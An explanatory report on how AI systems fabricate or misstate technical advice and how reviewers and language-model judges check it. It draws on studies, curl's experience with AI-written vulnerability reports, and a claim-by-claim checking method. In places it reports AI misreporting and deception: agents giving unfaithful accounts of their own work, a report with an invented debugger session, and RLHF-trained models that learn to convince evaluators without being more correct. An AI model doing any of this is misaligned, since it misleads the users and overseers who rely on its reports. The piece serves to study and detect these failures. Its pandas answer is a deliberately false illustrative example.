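# Checking AI-generated technical advice for fabricated content, and why language-model judges miss it

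## What fabricated technical advice is and how often it occurs

Fabricated technical advice is guidance from an AI system that refers to things that do not exist, such as a software package nobody has published or a command option no program accepts. It is one kind of error that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants, make in technical writing. Technical advice means any answer that someone intends to act on in technical work, whether code, commands, configuration, explanations, diagnoses or recommendations.

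Developers ask for all of these. In *What Makes ChatGPT Effective for Software Issue Resolution?*, Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2025) sorted 686 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and early 2024 that developers had linked in issue threads on the code-hosting site GitHub. Requests for new code were the most common (196), followed by questions about particular libraries and tools (182) and help with bugs (120). Fewer asked for advice on system design or an explanation of existing code. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to, but more distrusted the output (46%) than trusted it (33%), according to Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*.

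### Four kinds of error

People often call any false output of a language model a hallucination. That word is too broad for someone who has to find the errors, because the four kinds that matter here need different checks.

A fabrication refers to something that does not exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 models on 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil as stated. One prompt asked for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a nonexistent package described as being on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, supplied an install command, a set of configuration options and a security tip, and 16 of the 17 models went wrong on this prompt. Such answers waste time and also create a security risk, because an attacker can register the invented name and anyone who then runs the install command gets the attacker's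 code.

A technical inaccuracy is a false statement about something that exists. For example, Helm is a tool that installs and upgrades applications on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. An answer might recommend the option `--hide-notes` to remove the notes from the output of `helm template`. The option exists, but according to Helm's documentation it has no effect, because that output never includes notes.

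An outdated claim was true of an earlier version but is no longer true. Helm 3 let users pass their own program directly to the `--post-renderer` option, but Helm 4 accepts only the name of a plugin, so an instruction that worked for years now fails. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors anachronistic. It records which functions and parameters existed in each of 29 versions of three Python libraries, so a lookup can show whether a wrong name belongs to another version or to none of the recorded ones.

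An answer with faulty logic can use only real names and describe the tools correctly, yet still fail to solve the problem. Dasu, Kundu and Tan give the example of quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, with a wrong boundary in the step that divides the list. Code like this often runs without errors but returns wrong results. To tell such a bug from a fabrication, they propose asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without changing what it refers to. It could repair the quicksort, but not a program that imports the nonexistent module `torchtext.secure_tokenizers`, because the import itself has to be removed.

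The lines between these categories are not always clear. For example, a model may choose a real function that is wrong for the purpose. Dasu and colleagues count this as an ordinary error if the function could meet the requirement under some interpretation, and as a hallucination if the model claims the function does something it doesn't. Under the definitions above, the second case is a technical inaccuracy. Disagreements over how to classify an error matter less if the reviewer asks what would prove the statement wrong.

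A reader can usually confirm faulty logic from the text alone. Someone who has the code and knows the task can trace the quicksort by hand on a list of five numbers and watch it fail, although a function is sometimes wrong only because of what another file in the project does. The other three kinds have to be checked against an outside source. The name `dotenv-vault-lite` looks like that of a real package, so a reviewer has to check the npm registry to confirm that it is invented. A wrong default looks as plausible as the right one, so the reviewer has to check the documentation or the source code. To check an outdated claim, the reviewer needs the documentation for the version the reader runs, and therefore has to know which version that is. Someone who spots one of these errors without looking anything up is relying on memory, which is also a source outside the text and not always a reliable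 one.

Running the code provides some of this outside evidence, but not all of it. Dasu and colleagues labelled each hallucination by the earliest stage at which ordinary programming tools would catch it. Some would not parse, and others would parse but fail when the program tried to install, import or call something that does not exist. The remaining 43% could compile and run, and the falsehood was only in a comment, a name or the accompanying explanation. Outdated calls can also go undetected. Cipollone and colleagues point out that a model that lacks information about a library change tends to use familiar functions that still run in the newer version, so no error message prompts anyone to check.

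### How often current systems make these errors

The most useful recent figures on software documentation come from *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI agents a copy of an open source project together with a code change or a report of a gap in the documentation. The agents had to decide whether the documentation needed an update and, if so, write it. They ran on 2026 models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.8 Max. An audit of 1,267 of the resulting patches (proposed edits) found that 6.1% contained fabricated content, meaning an invented interface, command, behaviour, version requirement or guarantee. Six times as many (36.6%) contained technical inaccuracies, which misstated the scope, default, lifecycle or compatibility of something real.

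One of the inaccuracies concerned how Helm 4 changes an application on a cluster. Either Helm works out the changes itself (client-side apply) or the Kubernetes server does (server-side apply), which works better when several tools manage the same resources. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that Helm 4 uses server-side apply by default when installing or upgrading. This is true for new installations, but upgrades keep whichever method the application used before, according to Helm's documentation. Everything that Helm 3 installed therefore stays on client-side apply unless the user sets the `--server-side` option. An administrator who relied on the agent's claim when upgrading an old installation would wrongly believe it had switched to server-side apply.

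The same patch gave the correct distinction further down, so a careful reader could have noticed the contradiction but would have needed the documentation to tell which passage was right. Liu and colleagues class the sentence as an inaccuracy because the feature exists, but they concede that stretching a feature beyond its real conditions could also reasonably count as hallucination. They found many patches in which behaviour that holds only under narrow conditions was presented as a general rule. The agents' logs showed that in 33.1% of submissions the agent had not inspected the decisive evidence and had filled the gap with a plausible assumption. In 26.3% it had looked at relevant evidence but misread it or drawn too broad a rule from it.

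These numbers may not be fully reliable. Two of the five authors disclose that they work at Promptless, a company that builds documentation agents and may therefore have a stake in how general-purpose agents perform. The paper does not state clearly whether people or models assigned the audit labels, which matters because the line between fabrication and inaccuracy is blurred. The reported rate of broken examples, 2.5% of patches, is probably too low because the authors checked commands and examples against the available evidence but did not run every documented procedure. The agents had no internet access, but this probably accounts for few of the errors. In the 683 runs on tasks where no agent produced an acceptable patch, agents tried only 10 times to fetch outside evidence that a correct patch needed and the supplied files lacked.

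Other studies report rates from about 2% to well over 50%, but these aren't directly comparable, first because the studies count different things. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) found that about 6% of single checkable facts in a coding agent's replies were wrong, while 22–23% of whole replies contained at least one error. The two figures are compatible. If each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent, a reply with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 6%, that probability is 22% for four claims and 46% for ten. Longer replies are therefore more likely to contain an error even if each sentence is equally reliable.

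At the low end, *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) counts individual claims about file locations in the notes that software projects keep for coding agents. It puts the real error rate between 1.8% and 2.7%, with the errors split between paths that never existed and paths that had gone stale. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) counts whole reports that agents give of their own work, and finds an unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the sampled reports. Because the first rate is per claim and the second is per report, they don't show whether agents are worse at describing their own work than projects are at describing their files.

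The task matters just as much. The models that Dasu and colleagues tested hallucinated in 54% of their responses to the impossible requests, but all of those requests were designed to induce hallucination, and all 17 models were open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Small changes in the prompt also had a large effect on the rate. Models caught a misspelled name of a real package 86% of the time, but they wrote code for a correctly spelled fictional package 94% of the time. Phrasing a request as routine work instead of as a question raised the hallucination rate by 21 percentage points. The choice of prompt explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of model explained only 15%.

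The documentation agents had access to the whole repository, whereas Cipollone and colleagues asked models to reproduce the parameters of library functions from memory, without tools or documentation. Parameters from the wrong version generally made up 6–14% of the results, and parameters that appeared in no version made up 7–42%, depending on the library and the model. Some of the latter may be valid, because certain Python functions accept arguments that their official signature does not list. These figures are evidence of what models remember, but much weaker evidence of how an agent would perform with access to the documentation.

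Studies also define hallucination differently. *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) reports hallucinations in answers to 58.3% of questions on average, but it counts incorrect as well as invented information. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) found non-existent library features in 8.1–40% of responses, mostly from models several years old. *LAAF* (2026), which reviews research on hallucination more widely, gives no pooled frequency because the studies use incompatible definitions, prompts and domains. There is therefore no single rate of fabrication to quote, and anyone who needs one for a particular system has to measure it on that system's own work.

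### Judges and their error rates

Measuring how often fabrication occurs requires many verdicts, and expert verdicts take a lot of time. Mohammed and colleagues spent an average of 12 person-hours on each grading rubric for a benchmark of only 15 questions. For the documentation benchmark, a project maintainer needed roughly 30 minutes to an hour to write one rubric. That benchmark's automatically generated rubrics contain 3,273 criteria, so grading a full set of patches from seven agents would take nearly 23,000 decisions.

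For this reason evaluators often use a language model, called a judge, to grade another model's output, a technique known as LLM-as-a-judge. Older automatic measures compare the words of an answer with those of a reference answer, which works poorly for open-ended questions because a good answer can take many forms. A judge can apply a rubric written in ordinary language, so evaluators can adapt it to a new task by changing the rubric. Judges are also cheap. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured a cost of about $12 per 1,000 judgments for GPT-6 at a low reasoning setting, with a typical wait of about two seconds per judgment. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) estimates $0.60 per item for three human raters who spend a minute each on a non-technical task. Reviewers with the expertise to check technical details, such as a Helm default, will charge more and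 take longer.

For three of the four kinds of error, it is crucial what a judge receives along with the answer. An output-only judge gets only the answer and perhaps the question. An informed judge also gets material that would prove the answer right or wrong, such as documentation, source passages or test results. Dasu and colleagues used an informed judge, Claude Opus 4.6, to grade their models' responses. With each response, it received a note explaining why the request was impossible, for example that nobody had published the package. They compared its verdicts with human labels on 138 responses. The counts below treat hallucinated responses as faulty and all others as sound.

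| Human label | Judge flagged it | Judge passed it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faulty | 42 | 3 | 45 |
| Sound | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 47 | 91 | 138 |

The missed-error rate is the share of faulty outputs that a checker passes, here 3 of 45, or 7%. Recall is its complement, the share of faulty outputs that the checker flags, 42 of 45, or 93%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the checker flags, 5 of 93, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are faulty, 42 of 47, or 89%. These are good results, but the judge had the decisive fact, and its designers had adjusted its grading rules against human labels. The results are therefore little evidence of how well a judge that sees only the output would do on the same responses.

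A single accuracy figure doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms. A checker that passed all 138 responses would be right 67% of the time, because 93 of them were sound, but it would miss every error. Precision depends on how common errors are in the material. About a third of the responses in the table were faulty. Suppose the same judge, with the same missed-error and false-alarm rates, checked 1,000 outputs of which 6.1% were faulty, the share of documentation patches with fabricated content. It would catch about 57 of the 61 faulty outputs and wrongly flag about 50 of the 939 sound ones. Precision would fall from 89% to 53%, meaning that nearly half of the flags would be false alarms.

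## What reviewers miss when they only read the answer

Many teams rely on a person to read an AI system's answer before anyone acts on it. Researchers know less than you might expect about how many errors that person catches. In one direct measurement, programmers overlooked 39% of wrong answers, but the study was small and used a 2023 model, and its participants did more than read the answers.

### Experiments on catching errors

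In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They compared the answers sentence by sentence with the accepted human answers, documentation and tutorials, and found errors in 52% of the answers. We can't infer much about current models from that figure, but the second half of the study is still useful because it tested readers.

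Twelve programmers, most of them students, had 20 minutes each to judge answers to up to eight of the questions. For every question, they saw ChatGPT's answer and a human one in the same format and had to guess which was which. ChatGPT's answer was wrong for five of the eight. Participants failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time, although they could run the code, read documentation and search anywhere on the web except Stack Overflow and ChatGPT. All twelve ran part of at least one answer and seven looked up unfamiliar terms, so the miss rate might have been higher if they had only read the answers. They were also in a hurry, getting through five questions on average, or about two minutes per answer including the time to fill in the ratings.

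The participants were much better at recognising ChatGPT's style than its mistakes. They identified the machine-written answer 81% of the time, going by its formal language, structure and length. Six blamed a lack of expertise for missing errors, but knowing a topic was not significantly related to catching errors in it. With 12 people and 56 pairs of ratings, the study could have detected only a strong relation.

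Newer experiments have not settled how many faults reviewers catch. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, had 32 practitioners review four short Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all of the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Participants spent longer looking at the labelled passages, up to 60% longer where the code was more complex. Their eyes still moved across the code in jumps of similar length, which the researchers take as a sign that they read it no more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults to make the task realistic, but the researchers did not count how many of them the participants found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

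An AI-written review may not help a human reviewer find the most serious errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which expert developers given a language model's reviews found more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones, and saved no time. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students often repaired bugs that an assistant had deliberately put into nearly correct code, succeeding immediately 90% of the time in one comparison. However, repairing a bug is a different skill from noticing that a plausible program is wrong.

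### What developers say about their own checking

Surveys cover more people than these experiments but provide weaker evidence because they rely on self-reports. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh. Only 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Another 44.8% said they read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% said they skimmed it or ran it straight away. Most of the thorough readers had at least eight years of experience. About half of the respondents with that much experience said they read everything, compared with about one in nine of those with up to seven years.

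Nearly all respondents (99.1%) had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 75.9% had received confidently worded answers that were out of date. These percentages count people rather than errors, so a developer who got one outdated answer in two years counts the same as one who gets them daily. They also leave out errors that nobody noticed, because respondents can report only the errors they know about.

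The same weakness affects the survey's strongest result. People who said they read carefully were less likely to say they accept code because it "looks right" (a correlation of −0.68 on a scale from −1 to 1), and they reported accepting fewer bugs (−0.53). Latif and colleagues caution that both answers come from the same person and may partly reflect general conscientiousness.

Because self-reports can be unreliable, the researchers also watched 14 developers build a small web application. One stopped the AI agent when its reasoning went wrong, but later could not find a small bug in the finished code. Another doubted the agent's output but accepted it because he did not want to waste the money he had spent on it. A survey question about trust would not have shown that he accepted code he distrusted.

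Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who build software by prompting an AI. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, well above the 25% in the Bangladeshi survey, but "checking" may mean no more than running the program once. Non-developers, novices and professionals were about equally aware that AI code can be faulty, but their ability to deal with faults depended on experience. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and users and non-users gave broadly similar answers. Most people who miss an error probably know that such errors occur, so a general warning is unlikely to help them much.

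Some people ask another model to check an AI's answer. A software engineering student in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) did this after having trouble with an answer, and the second model kept giving similar ones.

### Why wrong answers look right

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system more than it deserves and so check it less. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, describes two ways it affects code review. A reviewer may accept a bad suggestion, such as a routine that duplicates an existing one, or overlook something the system left out, such as a test. Omissions are especially hard to notice because no line looks suspicious.

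Spinellis also points out that AI assistance removes a safeguard. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change will probably not work. But a reviewer can approve an AI-generated change that already passes the automated tests while wrongly believing they understand it. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they can explain devices such as can openers and photocopiers, and Spinellis suspects the same is true of code.

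Fluent wording adds to the problem. A clear, confident explanation from a person is often some evidence that they know the subject, but a language model can write that way whether or not it is right. Kabir and colleagues compared 2,000 ChatGPT answers with human answers to the same questions and found that ChatGPT used about 10% fewer tentative words such as "perhaps". When they asked participants why they had missed errors, seven of the 12 mentioned how logical, comprehensive and readable the explanations were. One developer in the Bangladeshi survey merged a change after a quick skim because the model had supplied a tidy summary of the edge cases it claimed to handle. "The confident tone did the reviewing for me," the developer wrote. Style can also sway language-model judges.

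Invented names are also convincing because a model generates text that is likely given what came before, so a name it makes up tends to follow the conventions of real ones. The fictional `dotenv-vault-lite` in Dasu and colleagues' prompts, for instance, adds a common ending to the name of a real package, `dotenv-vault`. Knowing the conventions doesn't help a reader spot such a name. Made-up version numbers are hard to spot for the same reason. One developer whom Latif and colleagues observed sets up projects by hand because Claude sometimes chooses a package version that doesn't exist.

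Training can make errors harder to spot. Companies commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge a model's output before and after this training, with roughly three to ten minutes for each item. After the training, the output convinced people more often but was not correct more often. People accepted about 18 percentage points more of the wrong programs and about 24 points more of the wrong answers to questions about long texts. The trained model made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for, and its programs were harder to read. The models were far weaker than today's, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But training still rewards convincing errors wherever it relies on approval from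 people who cannot reliably tell correct answers from wrong ones.

### The cost of checking: vulnerability reports at curl

Experts can catch fabrications that fool other readers, but they need time to do it. Anyone may report a suspected security flaw to the maintainers of curl, an open source tool for transferring data over networks. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, analyzed one AI-written report in an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The report cited a function that did not exist, described a crash that does not happen, and included as evidence the output of a debugger session that never took place.

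Debugger output is normally good evidence of a flaw, but when it may be fake, someone has to look through the source code or try to reproduce the crash before rejecting the report. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four of the seven people on curl's security team for half an hour to three hours each, a total of 1.5 to 12 hours of expert work. Some of them might have only three hours a week for curl. At the time, about 20% of submissions were "AI slop", and only about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities.

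Stenberg tried several deterrents, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. He required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming only partly worked, and in January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities.

In *ignore the slop* (October 2026), Stenberg wrote that invented reports had been "practically gone" since the spring. The project had received hundreds of vulnerability reports in the previous few months, all made with some help from AI. They were typically accurate but far too long, and often included code that reproduced the problem.

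Better reports did not reduce the work. Stenberg said in his talk that they take longer to assess, and there are many more of them. The project announced in *curl summer of bliss* that it would accept no vulnerability reports in July 2026. By late October, about ten reports were arriving every day, according to Stenberg's weekly mail of October 24. He also mentioned there a rise in AI-assisted code contributions, and he suspects that some of the people submitting them don't understand the changes their agents have made.

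A batch of reports from November 2026 shows what the remaining errors look like. Curl had signed up for a service in which Anthropic scans open source projects for security flaws, and the first scan produced 45 claimed vulnerabilities. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers agreed with five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and decided three weren't bugs at all. The last report had the issue backwards and recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

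Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, and most of the disagreement was over whether that problem threatened security. The curl project had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which explains part of the disagreement. A reviewer looking only for nonexistent functions would probably have passed most of these reports. To correct them, the maintainers had to know how people use curl and what an attacker could do with each bug.

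Producing claims is also much cheaper than checking them. Stenberg's talk quotes a calculation by Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of one large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them would cost $128,000 if each took an engineer 30 minutes.

### What reading can find

A careful reader can catch an error without looking anything up when the proof is in the text. Kabir and colleagues give the example of a loop that runs only while a number is both below 0 and above 10, which is impossible. In another case, someone asked about the differences between public, private and protected access in Java, and ChatGPT explained the general concepts at length without getting to the differences. A reader can also notice when an answer contradicts itself, as the Helm patch did.

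Reading code sometimes reveals faults that a test run does not. Latif and colleagues describe code that worked in a demonstration but relied on outdated packages, or whose server and web page had become incompatible in the data they exchanged. In one case, a fix had silently disabled user input validation. The developers who caught such faults were those who had set aside time to read the code.

Missing steps are harder to see than wrong ones. Following the instructions in order and checking where each step gets what it needs helps reviewers find them. If a command reads a configuration file that no earlier step creates, the reader either has that file already or is missing an instruction.

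A reader can also check whether the answer specifies the version it applies to. If it doesn't, the reader can't tell from the text alone whether advice like the old instruction for Helm's `--post-renderer` option still holds, but can find out which version is installed before following it.

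## Splitting an answer into claims and choosing a check for each

A single answer often contains statements that need different checks. Take an invented example. Someone uses version 2 of pandas, a Python library for working with tables, and wants to load a CSV file (a plain-text table with commas between the fields) in which some rows are malformed. An AI system answers:

> Pass `skip_bad_lines=True` to `read_csv`. In older scripts, `error_bad_lines=False` still works. You can also use `on_bad_lines="skip"`, which drops rows with too few fields as well.

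This answer contains four claims, and only one is true, but the wording doesn't show which. The pandas reference page for `read_csv` lists nearly 50 parameters, with names such as `skip_blank_lines` and `skipinitialspace`, so few people could tell from memory whether `skip_bad_lines` is among them. A reviewer who rates the answer as a whole may look up one name, find it and pass the rest. It is safer to list the claims separately and choose for each the easiest check that could prove it false.

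### Extracting the claims

A claim is a statement that evidence could show to be true or false. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, set three requirements for extracting claims from a text. If the text is true, every extracted claim must be true. Together, the claims must cover all the checkable information in the text. Each claim must include enough context for someone to check it on its own.

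Their work is about fact-checking in general, and technical advice needs one adjustment. Factcheck-GPT, one of the tools they compared, classes instructions as non-claims. But "Pass `skip_bad_lines=True`" is useful only if the parameter exists, so the reviewer has to rewrite it as the statement "`read_csv` accepts `skip_bad_lines=True`". Code needs the same treatment, because using a package, function or option implies that it exists.

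Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson show how a sentence about plastic bag bans in two states could eventually yield the claim that California exists. A practical rule is to stop when one check can settle the whole claim. The parameter `on_bad_lines` and its value `"skip"` can stay together, since one entry in the reference covers both. The claim that the setting exists is separate from the claim about what it does to short rows, because the setting could be real and the description wrong.

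A claim should include any context that could change the verdict. "Still works" has to become "still works in pandas 2", because the claim could be true of one version and false of another. Adding the name of the user's file would make no difference. Metropolitansky and Larson put added words in square brackets to distinguish them from the original. Their extraction program, Claimify, sets a sentence aside if it has several possible meanings and the context doesn't settle which is right. In technical advice, it is better to treat such a sentence as a fault, since the person following the advice will have to pick one of the meanings.

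Someone who knows the subject may also unknowingly correct an error while writing the claim down. The extraction prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore requires the model to copy each claim exactly, even if it looks wrong. The prompt also limits the model to ten claims per answer, which would leave part of a long answer unchecked.

Language models can extract claims fairly reliably, but they leave things out. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found that one misrepresented the original and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. Metropolitansky and Larson compared four extraction methods on answers from Microsoft's Copilot and found that 89–99% of the claims followed from the source. However, the method with the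 highest percentage captured only 56% of the checkable details, while the other three captured 87–92%. These tests used GPT-4o, an old model by now, and newer ones may omit less. It still makes sense to check the finished list against the answer for omissions.

### Matching each claim to a check

The next step is to label each claim by the kind of evidence that could refute it. Existence claims are about whether something with a given name exists, and a false one is a fabrication. Version claims are about whether something holds in a particular release, and may be outdated. Behaviour claims are about what something does, and may be inaccurate. A lookup settles most of these, but if the documentation is unclear about behaviour, a small test may be quicker than more reading.

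A diagnosis is a claim about what caused a problem. The reviewer can test it by removing the supposed cause and seeing whether the problem goes away. A recommendation is a claim that a course of action suits the reader's purpose. It usually rests on factual claims that the reviewer can check separately, but whether it suits the reader also depends on what the reader needs, and sometimes the only way to find out is to try it.

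The pandas answer contains the first three types:

| Claim about pandas 2 | Type | Cheapest check that could refute it | Consequence if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_csv` accepts `skip_bad_lines=True` | Existence | Look for the name in the parameter list | The call stops with an error |
| `read_csv` still accepts `error_bad_lines=False` | Version | Look in the parameter list for the installed version, and in the release notes for a removal | The call stops with an error |
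| `on_bad_lines="skip"` is a valid setting | Existence | Find the parameter and its permitted values in the reference | The call stops with an error |
| `on_bad_lines="skip"` drops rows with too few fields | Behaviour | Read the definition of a bad line, or load a small file with one short row | Incomplete rows stay in the table unnoticed |

A check is only useful if a false claim would fail it. Suppose the reviewer tests the claim about short rows on a file whose only malformed row has too many fields. The row disappears, which seems to confirm the answer, but the reviewer has learned nothing about short rows because the file had none.

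Some claims will remain open after a reasonable effort, and the reviewer should record them as unresolved instead of passing them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, a study of the reasoning that coding agents write down as they work. GPT-5.6 Luna extracted 76,537 claims from 400 runs by four open-weight models. An agent running on Luna then checked the claims against the original code and documentation, with different instructions for each type of claim. For example, it traced the relevant code to check a claim about existing code, and looked for a counterexample to a claim that a fix would work. It found support for 81.8% of the claims, refuted 11.2% and left 7.1% unresolved.

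Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the refuted claims and confirmed that 86.3% were faulty, which suggests that at least 9.6% of all claims were. Of the confirmed errors, 11.3% referred to something nonexistent or to the wrong object. More than half misstated what a real object does, and another quarter applied a true statement too broadly. Looking up names takes little effort, but on these figures it would miss most of the errors. The documentation patches that Liu and colleagues audited also contained far more inaccuracies than fabrications.

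### Checking the most harmful claims first

A reviewer who can't check everything should start with the claim that would do the most damage if it were false. In the pandas answer, that is the claim about short rows. A parameter that doesn't exist causes an error the first time someone runs the code, so they know to look for another. If the claim about short rows is false, the code still runs, and the user works with data they wrongly believe they have cleaned.

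Most faulty claims in the agents' reasoning did no visible harm. Wang and colleagues found at least one faulty claim in 205 of the 212 runs that solved their task. In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's reasoning included the false claim that all the existing compatibility fixes in a web browser used automatically generated names. The new fix it added did use such a name, so the mistake didn't matter.

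Of the 188 incorrect patches, 127 had at least one defect that the researchers traced to a faulty claim. These claims made up only about one in 26 of the faulty claims in the failed runs. When the researchers corrected one of these claims and asked the agent to revise its patch, the agent fixed the related defect 89% of the time. In one case, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a method to validate cache settings and claimed that the program would call it when loading the configuration. The program validated only the top-level sections and never called the method, so it kept accepting invalid settings.

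The share of harmful errors is probably higher in advice that reaches a user. An agent can discover a mistake in its own reasoning later in the run, before the patch depends on it, but only the reader can catch a mistake in its final answer. The study still suggests a useful way to rank claims, by what would go wrong if the reader acted on each one and it were false.

### How often each type of claim is wrong

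Leith checked an agent's replies to its user in much the same way. The replies come from the development of Extractor, a 21,000-line Python program that reconstructs the message formats used in Apple's software. Claude models wrote the whole program over several weeks, in response to 678 instructions.

GPT-5.6 Sol split the 678 replies into 9,967 components. Leith kept the 6,818 that appeared in a concluding paragraph, a bolded takeaway or a summary table, where people are most likely to read them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 independently sorted these by type and agreed on about 90%. Roughly two-thirds were checkable facts, such as the number of tests that had passed, and about a sixth were proposed fixes. The rest were explanations of how existing code works, diagnoses of problems, and statements with nothing to check.

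The type of claim determined which evidence counted. The checking models judged facts and explanations against the code as it stood when Claude replied, which they could run, search or read. For diagnoses and proposed fixes, they had to look at what happened afterwards, for example whether a fix aimed at the supposed cause removed the problem. A script collected the first evidence for each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 then scored the claim and gathered more evidence until it found nothing new, which took at most two extra rounds. Both models used the resulting evidence to score a sample of about 3,900 claims, and a human researcher reviewed their disagreements and clarified the scoring rules.

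| Type of claim | Number scored by Claude | Accurate according to Claude (95% interval) | Accurate according to GPT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Checkable fact | 2,461 | 94.3% (93.3–95.2%) | 94.4% |
| Explanation of a mechanism | 418 | 91.1% (88.0–93.5%) | 89.5% |
| Diagnosis of a root cause | 308 | 89.3% (85.3–92.3%) | 90.5% |
| Proposed fix | 712 | 79.4% (76.2–82.2%) | 79.8% |

The figure for proposed fixes understates their accuracy because it counts as inaccurate 107 proposals that the user didn't adopt, and a user can turn down a sound proposal because the benefit is too small. Without those proposals, accuracy rises to 93.4%, close to the figure for checkable facts. Explanations and diagnoses don't clearly differ in accuracy, since their intervals overlap and their order reverses between the two models.

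The table does support the conclusion that explanations and diagnoses were wrong nearly twice as often as plain facts. Wang and colleagues found a larger gap in the agents' reasoning. Their checking agent refuted 5.5% of claims about what the task required, 13.5% of claims about existing code and 14.7% of claims about how a fix would work. A model can usually read a requirement in the task description, but it has to infer how code behaves, often after reading only part of it. Plain facts still need checking, because they were so common in Leith's replies that they probably accounted for more errors than explanations and diagnoses combined.

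Some of the errors would have been easy to catch. Claude wrote that certain functions were called "millions of times", although it had counted the calls 33 seconds earlier and the highest count was 296,681. In another case, the user couldn't find a file, and Claude said the file was in Claude's own working environment. Claude then ran the same command there and got the same error. The file had never existed, because earlier attempts to create it had failed silently. Claude also proposed raising a limit in the program to recover missing values, but a bug elsewhere was causing the problem, and a test at up to 30 times the original limit recovered none of them.

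About one in four or five replies had at least one error, not counting errors in proposed fixes. Including proposed fixes raises the share to 29.5%, probably in part because of the rejected proposals. But Leith set aside about a third of the components and scored only a sample of the rest, so some replies may contain errors that nobody looked for.

These results come from a single codebase written by one company's models, so the rates may not hold for other projects or agents. Models also did most of the checking. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed closely with Claude, but it worked from evidence that Claude had helped to collect, so a gap in that evidence could have misled both. A human researcher with access to all the project's records checked 400 verdicts and agreed with 93.3% of those on proposed fixes and 96.6–98.2% on the other types. Applying the researcher's corrections would have changed each accuracy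 figure by at most 0.6 percentage points.

### Writing criteria for a grader

Someone who hands the checking to another person or a model has to turn the claims into grading criteria. If a criterion is vague, graders have to supply their own standard. Liu and colleagues tried to avoid this in their documentation benchmark by limiting each criterion to one observable decision. For example, if a new version of Helm accepts a settings file that contains several documents, graders can use three criteria to check whether the documentation states that Helm processes the documents in order, that later values take precedence, and that nested settings are merged. A criterion such as "explains multi-document values well" would be too vague.

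A good criterion also specifies what is enough to pass. One task involved a new data type in the version control tool Jujutsu. Values of this type need not be valid text. One criterion accepts the phrase "arbitrary bytes" and does not require a comparison with ordinary strings, so a grader can't fail a patch for omitting the comparison. Another criterion for the same task breaks the benchmark's rule by asking for three updated function signatures at once. GPT-5.6 Sol updated two of them and failed the criterion, the same result as if it had updated none.

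The benchmark has three kinds of criteria. Requirements always apply, while conditional criteria apply only if the patch meets a stated condition. Guardrails prohibit things such as an invented command or an unsafe recovery step, and a patch loses a point for violating one but gains nothing for complying. The score is the number of criteria passed minus guardrails violated, as a percentage of the requirements and conditional criteria that apply, with a minimum of zero.

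An average like this can hide a serious error. Suppose 20 criteria apply, and a patch passes 18 but contains one invented command. It would score 100 × (18 − 1) / 20 = 85. Liu and colleagues therefore mark some criteria as critical and cap the score at 60 if a patch fails any of them. Inventing a public interface is a typical critical defect, so this patch would score 60. The cap is a policy choice, and the researchers did not derive it from how maintainers treat such patches.

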